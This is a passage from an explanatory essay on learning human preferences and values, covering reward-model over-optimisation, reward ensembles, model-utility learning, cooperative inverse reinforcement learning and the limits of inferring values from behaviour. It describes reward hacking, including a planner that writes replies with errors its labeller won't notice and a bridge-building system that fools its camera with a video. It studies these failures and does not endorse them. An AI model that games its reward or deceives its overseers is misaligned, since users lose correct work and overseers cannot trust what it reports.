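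In an example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model but 996th with the penalty, while a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from formatting. "Ordinary" here means typical of the language model's output, not of anything a person has approved. In the employee's case, the 95 ignored drafts could help train such a penalty, but it would lower the score of an unusual draft that she would have loved.

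*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer for being far from the average ordinary answer in feature space, with the distance in each direction divided by how much ordinary answers vary along it. Biased discriminant analysis measures distance in much the same way when it uses only the liked items. Ricin in a burrito would count heavily on this measure, because the amount of ricin doesn't vary among ordinary burritos.

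Another approach trains several reward models and distrusts an answer if they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula,

cautious reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β is the weight on the penalty for leaving the original model. Suppose three reward models give one draft 4, 4 and 4, and another 8, 8 and −4. Both average 4.

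| β | Draft scored 4, 4, 4 | Draft scored 8, 8, −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large (the average) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4 | −2.9 |
| Close to 0 (the worst score) | 4 | −4 |

Disagreement between models reveals only the mistakes they don't share. Three models trained on the same burritos might all ignore ricin and give a poisoned burrito a high score.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They first trained a model with DPO at three strengths of penalty for leaving the reference model, then trained it further against a set of reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The evidence is thin. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance level of under 5 per cent can't be right. The gap between proxy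 and true reward was negative for most of the training, meaning that by their own definition the proxy had usually risen less than true performance. The same setting also changed the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first-stage penalty. They may still be right that the most cautious setting isn't always best, because a system that never goes beyond its examples isn't useful.

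Developers can also collect new labels from people as the system changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

New labels can't help much if the category has the wrong form. Suppose the employee's program uses the two-class rule, finds the gushing one-liner and shows it to her, and she rejects it. The average of her three rejections moves to length 4.7 and warmth 5.3, close to the average of her approvals. The one-liner, at length 0 and warmth 10, is still nearer to the approved average, so the program continues to accept it and give it the highest score of any draft. Among her earlier examples, the only change is that the program now rejects the length-5 draft she approved. The small circle around her three approvals excluded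 the one-liner before she saw it.

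## Whether a category of good things amounts to a person's values

Predicting which drafts an employee likes is still far from learning what she values. Value learning aims at systems that could act for her more widely, for example by running her whole customer service. Some alignment researchers have considered building such systems in the same basic way, by learning a category of good outcomes from a few labelled examples.

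### The case for a few examples

The best argument for this approach is that if the system already has the concept of what is good, the examples only have to point to it, not teach it. Steiner compares this to talking with an ancient Roman. With some gestures and broken Latin, a visitor could get the Roman to pick out horses. A program that recognises horses might have to be very long, but the Roman already has the concept, so the label "equus" needs only a dozen or so bits. Potassium-40, a radioactive isotope, is physically much simpler than a horse, but the Roman would need long lessons before he could recognise it.

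A few examples can supply the twelve bits needed to pick one concept out of 4,096. By the size principle, if a category covers a thousandth of all items, three examples drawn at random from it favour it over the category "everything" by a billion to one.

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala adds that human values, like most other concepts, are hard to define and can't be fully described in a brief sentence. He therefore treats learning values as a special case of learning any non-trivial concept.

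Steiner's 2015 post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, sketched how labelled examples might point to a category. The system sorts everything it knows about into clusters, but must keep the labelled examples together in one. It varies the number of clusters until that one is statistically similar to the others. When the system learns more about the world, it can use the stored examples to find the cluster again in its new understanding. Steiner admitted that the sketch skipped the hardest part, learning a representation in which such clusters exist.

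In 2018, he examined a fuller design that another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, had called model-utility learning. It has three parts.

1. An unsupervised learner builds a model of the world and predicts how it will change.
2. A classifier uses this model and some labelled examples of good behaviour to learn which sequences of events are good.
3. A planner follows strategies that lead to sequences the classifier rates as strongly good.

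Demski explains the appeal in *Stable Pointers to Value II* with the example of a system that learns to build bridges. If its classifier judges camera images, the system could succeed by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. The developer could label this trick as a negative example, but would have to foresee every other trick too. A classifier that judges the system's model of the world might reject even an unfamiliar trick for the right reason, because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge.

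### Why the labels point to the wrong concept

Demski and Steiner both found a serious flaw in this design. The concept "what people label as good" fits the labels at least as well as the concept "good" does, and fits them better if people make mistakes.

Suppose the employee labels 100 replies and gets five wrong because she misses errors in the refund figures. The intended concept is "replies that treat the customer correctly". If the system assumes that 5 per cent of labels are wrong, her labels have a probability of 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵ under the intended concept. A rival concept, "replies she would approve", could predict all 100 labels with certainty, which would make them about 420 million times as probable as under the intended concept.

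The rival concept is more complicated because it has to describe what she overlooks, so a preference for simple concepts counts against it. With five labels and no mistakes, its advantage in fit is only 1.3 to 1, and the learner may well choose the simpler concept. More labels of the same kind can increase that advantage and so make the problem worse. A capable planner that had learned the rival concept might write replies whose errors she wouldn't notice. Steiner expects this kind of failure only when an AI is very smart and works outside its training conditions.

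The distinction hardly matters for tone, which the employee can judge for herself, but it does for a refund figure that she can't check.

Demski discusses an even narrower rival, "the physical situations that people recorded and labelled for this system". Negative examples can't rule it out, because it fits every label by definition. He suggests asking people about made-up cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. People would still call it a bridge, but the narrow rival wouldn't include it. Such questions can't rule out the broader rival, "whatever people would say if asked", because it predicts every answer they give. The system would also have to explain its model in terms people understand, which he considers a large problem in itself.

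### Treating the person as a partner

Steiner calls the missing skill "reference", the ability to work out what someone is pointing at. In his account, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, lacks this skill because it is designed to copy whatever produced the data. He looked in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for something closer to reference.

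That paper defines a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff at each step,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for the reward parameters, which only the human observes. The robot does well only by serving the human's goals, so it has a reason to find out what they are, and the human has a reason to teach it.

Suppose the employee wants short emails above all, but the program assigns the same probability to her wanting warm ones above all. She writes one email, and then the program writes nine. It can write only short, cold emails or long, warm ones.

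| Email | Worth to someone who wants short emails | Worth to someone who wants warm emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short and warm | 10 | 10 |
| Short and cold | 8 | 0 |
| Long and warm | 0 | 8 |

If she writes her favourite, the short and warm email, the program learns nothing and has to guess. The expected total is 10 + 9 × 4 = 46. If she writes the short and cold one, the program can infer what she wants, and the total is 8 + 9 × 8 = 80. Her best example is therefore the short and cold email, even though she likes the short and warm one more. A program that merely copied her example would keep writing cold emails even after it could write short, warm ones.

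Such games are hard to solve. A plan for the human must include an action for every possible θ, so with five actions and ten possible values of θ there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also drops the assumption that the human is fully rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human did teach the robot, and the robot earned more reward for the human by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

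Steiner's example is a person who shows an AI strawberries. If none of them is plastic, a cooperative learner can infer that plastic ones are wrong, even though a realistic one could fool the person. But the system must first identify its partner. It might treat the employee as the other player, or it might choose the process that writes her clicks to a file, in which case it could again settle on "whatever gets labelled good". The developer has to specify "the employee" within the system's model of the world, which already requires the ability to refer that the method was meant to provide.

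For a simple email program, the developer can tie the partner's role to an account and a password. This works as long as nobody else uses the account and the program can't alter the records. A system that plans over a detailed model of the world has more ways to separate the person from the record.

Steiner then decided that the system would have to start with a deep understanding of people, but the models he imagined were too fine-grained to have a single part that was "the values". *Training human models is an unsolved problem* describes a related tension between models of people that have clear values and models that are true to human psychology. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner gives up on finding a separate object called "human values". A person's wish to go to the gym makes sense only in a description that also contains "go", "gym" and the person, not as a wish for a particular arrangement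 of atoms. A system that tries to extract the wish therefore has to extract much of its model of the person's world too.

### Degrees, sequences and contexts

Even a correctly labelled category leaves out much of what a person values, because a thing is either in the category or not, while values come in degrees. Suppose the employee values an ordinary good reply at 1, an inspired one at 10 and a bad one at −5. One draft has a 99 per cent chance of being ordinary and good, and another has a 70 per cent chance of being inspired. Otherwise, each draft is bad. A program that maximises the chance of a good reply sends the first, although its expected value is 0.94 and the second's is 5.5. To make this trade-off, the program needs the values 1, 10 and −5, which it can't get from labels that only mark drafts as acceptable or not.

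Values also apply to sequences of events. If a customer receives five replies in a row that each apologise warmly for the delay, every email is acceptable but the service is very poor. Steiner notes that people's concepts often involve duration and change, so any numerical score for their values would have to cover whole histories of the world. Model-utility learning does classify sequences, but there are far too many sequences to label. A correspondence of ten emails, with 100 acceptable drafts for each, could go 10²⁰ ways.

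What people judge good also depends on context. Steiner compares goodness to the word "heap", which has no exact definition and covers different things in different conversations. We accept this for heaps, but tend to think goodness has an essence that a system could extract. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models, mentions behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist. On their view, "preference" may be a convenient label for a mixture of psychological tendencies, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints. The employee may approve a draft with a disclaimer because the company's lawyers insist on one, and be glad to drop the disclaimer when they stop insisting.

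According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong proposes starting with simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. He then sorts these preferences into levels and combines them, from the top level down, into a single score for histories of the world.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, treats context as part of a value. He suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have received rewards, so that we come to value them for their own sake. The brain may record this value partly as a good or bad feeling attached to the concept, and the feeling can change with the person's state. For example, rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes but start to want and like them when short of salt.

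His definition also suggests that the right features may be psychological. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession can both cause sadness, though they may share no physical features. A classifier that measured only physical features would have no basis for grouping them.

Sotala argues that a record of preferences without reasons can't show how to extend them to new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little that they cared about, and air travel became possible. A system that had learned only the label "landowners control the space above" couldn't have judged that the change was worth making.

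Sotala proposes that a system map what a person finds rewarding, then the feelings attached to their concepts, and use these to rank outcomes. Where the person's values conflict, the system would predict how they would resolve the conflict after thinking it over. It would also apply the person's values to its own conduct, so it couldn't rewrite their mind to make them easier to please unless their present values allowed it. Sotala admits that the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against what they want to want. The outcome of reflection may also depend on the order in which someone considers their dilemmas, so a person may not have one final set of values.

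Armstrong makes a similar point about new circumstances in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026). A goal such as preventing human suffering refers to features of a model of the world, and may become undefined when the model changes, for instance if someone makes imperfect digital copies of people. He adds that a system can't just drop "suffering" from its goals when the concept stops fitting. Someone has to extend the concept, which involves moral choices that observation alone doesn't settle.

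### Separating preferences from mistakes

Sotala describes a psychological test called "Less Is More". Children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, so they get two. A system that assumed that their choices reflect their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

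*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour can't establish even the obvious explanation of why a person points at treats, which is that they want more treats and can't stop themselves pointing. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the same behaviour.

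Suppose the employee approves every short draft and rejects every long one.

| What she values | How she chooses | What a helpful program would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short replies | Picks what she values | Send short replies |
| Long replies | Always picks the opposite of what she values | Send long replies |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Making exactly the clicks she makes | Picks what she values | Leave her clicking as before |

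All four explanations predict every click perfectly, so collecting more clicks can't help us distinguish between them. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation, does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs makes that program only slightly longer, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. The last two rows are simpler still, because they can be built almost directly from a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person's biases needs much more detail. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that favours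 the true explanation.

The result also limits how much caution can help. Whatever a system does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning a person's values requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's reward or planner that can't be learned from observation. The methods in earlier sections already make one such assumption, that an approval usually means the person likes the item. Suppose a category fits all five of the employee's labels. If the program assumes that 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the probability of those labels is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The labels are equally probable under the opposite category if 95 per cent of labels are wrong. Assuming an error rate below one half rules out this second explanation, and few people would object to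 that assumption for a button marked "approve".

Random slips are therefore manageable, but systematic errors are harder to assume away. If the employee approves every draft that promises next-day delivery, she may care about making that promise, or she may only want to make promises the company can keep and wrongly believe that the warehouse can keep this one. In the second case, the program should stop making the promise. Her approvals are the same in both cases, so the program also needs information about her beliefs.

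### What caused an approval

Approvals can also mislead when the person makes no mistake. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) compare each prompt and pair of answers to a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice to the outcome. They ask when past choices show how the person's choice would change if the system changed one feature of an answer.

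Users' choices between answers can mislead a developer if the people who write a certain kind of prompt also have unusual tastes. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more technical questions and also prefer detailed answers. Suppose experts are 20 per cent of users but write 90 per cent of the technical questions, and that 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of other users prefer the detailed answer. In the data, 75 per cent of the choices on technical questions favour detail. If the developer gave the same questions to users at random, only 40 per cent of the choices would favour it.

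Fitting the reward to one person removes the differences between people, but her situations still differ. Suppose the employee approved every draft, and all the drafts to lawyers were formal while all those to regular customers were chatty. We can't tell from her approvals, however many there are, whether she would accept a chatty email to a lawyer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that when two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects from the data alone. They recommend targeted interventions, which here would mean writing the missing kind of draft and asking her about it.

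They also note that a feature's effect can depend on the task. The best length is shorter for a summary than for a story, so a single weight on brevity would be wrong for at least one of them.

### What language models already know

In a 2022 column summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that machines must grasp humanlike concepts in general before they can be taught ethical ones. This is less of an obstacle now that language models can discuss kindness or fairness at length. Wynn and colleagues also found that models with more humanlike similarity judgements gave a learning program better features for predicting moral ratings. This supports the claim that a system may already have the concept it needs.

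A model that has learned "good" from human writing has probably also learned "what people call good" and "what sounds good". A few labels on ordinary cases fit all three, so the labels don't isolate the first. A model can also represent a concept accurately without using it to choose actions. Training has to connect the concept to the model's choices, and the training methods described earlier optimise whichever score the labels produced.

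In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong says that the models are good at analysing concepts but fail to detect when a description they are given is wrong. His example builds on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, that Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and claiming that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was human. It recognised the story and even recommended using a chicken instead, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken.

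One commenter replied that the model had only a few words to go on, while Diogenes's audience could see the bird. That is a fair objection to a single informal test. But a system that acts for someone will often have to rely on other people's descriptions, some of them written to deceive it.

### Asking better questions

A system can also choose its questions, as PReF does. Suppose 4,096 concepts are equally likely. A question that splits the remaining concepts evenly gives one bit, so 12 such questions identify the right one. If each question separates only 1 per cent of the concepts from the rest, it gives about 0.08 bits on average, and the system needs about 150 questions. Well-chosen questions therefore reduce the number of labels needed. They can also separate features that always occur together, as with the chatty email to a lawyer.

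But the employee's answers are still behaviour, so the system needs an assumption about how they relate to what she values. It can ask her to check the refund figures before answering, since what she would approve after checking is a better target than her first answer. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define the end point of such improvements, an uncoerced answer from a reliably informed person. To inform her, the system has to summarise, because a complete list of atomic positions would be accurate but useless to her, and deciding what to include is a value judgement. Coercion is hard to define too. If a child is in danger and there is no time to explain, we would want the system to say "do this now", but we wouldn't want it to have let the danger develop.

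Armstrong and Mindermann are somewhat hopeful because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. If so, people already share some of the necessary assumptions, and a system could perhaps learn them by asking people to judge each other's mistakes. The developer would still have to decide whose judgements to trust.

### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single category with several named values. People compare two sequences of actions, saying which is better overall and which is better by each value, such as honesty or kindness. The system learns what each value means, called its grounding, from the answers about single values, and learns how much each person cares about each value from the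 overall answers.

For each value, the method learns a reward for every step and adds these up over a sequence. A person's overall score for the sequence is a weighted sum of these totals, much as in LoRe. The method groups people with similar weights and learns a way of acting for each group.

Suppose one way of handling a complaint scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and another scores 4 and 7. Someone who gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3 prefers the first, by 6.2 to 4.9. Someone who gives honesty 0.4 and kindness 0.6 prefers the second, by 5.8 to 4.4. They agree about which is more honest and disagree only about how much honesty matters. A single like or dislike would not show this agreement. The shared dimensions in LoRe and PReF could represent the same choices, but the comparisons used in those papers don't give any dimension a meaning.

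This approach addresses two of the mismatches, because it gives values degrees and trade-offs and judges whole sequences. It also makes strong assumptions. One is that the score is a weighted sum, which can't represent some people who want a compromise. If three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on honesty and kindness, a person who insists on some of both would choose the third. But its weighted score is never more than 4, and one of the other two always scores at least 5, whatever the weights.

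Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. They measure this agreement by coherence, which is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which a person disagrees with the shared meaning. If nine people each disagree on 4 per cent of comparisons and a tenth person disagrees on half, coherence is still 0.91. The tenth person may have an entirely different idea of kindness, and adjusting their weights wouldn't correct for that.

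The tests used two synthetic environments, so they don't show how well the method would work with real people's judgements. The method also needs more data from each new person than methods that summarise a user in a list of numbers, which is a drawback when someone has given only five labels. The developer also has to supply the list of values at the start. If the employee cares about her customers' privacy and privacy isn't on the list, the system has no weight to adjust for it.
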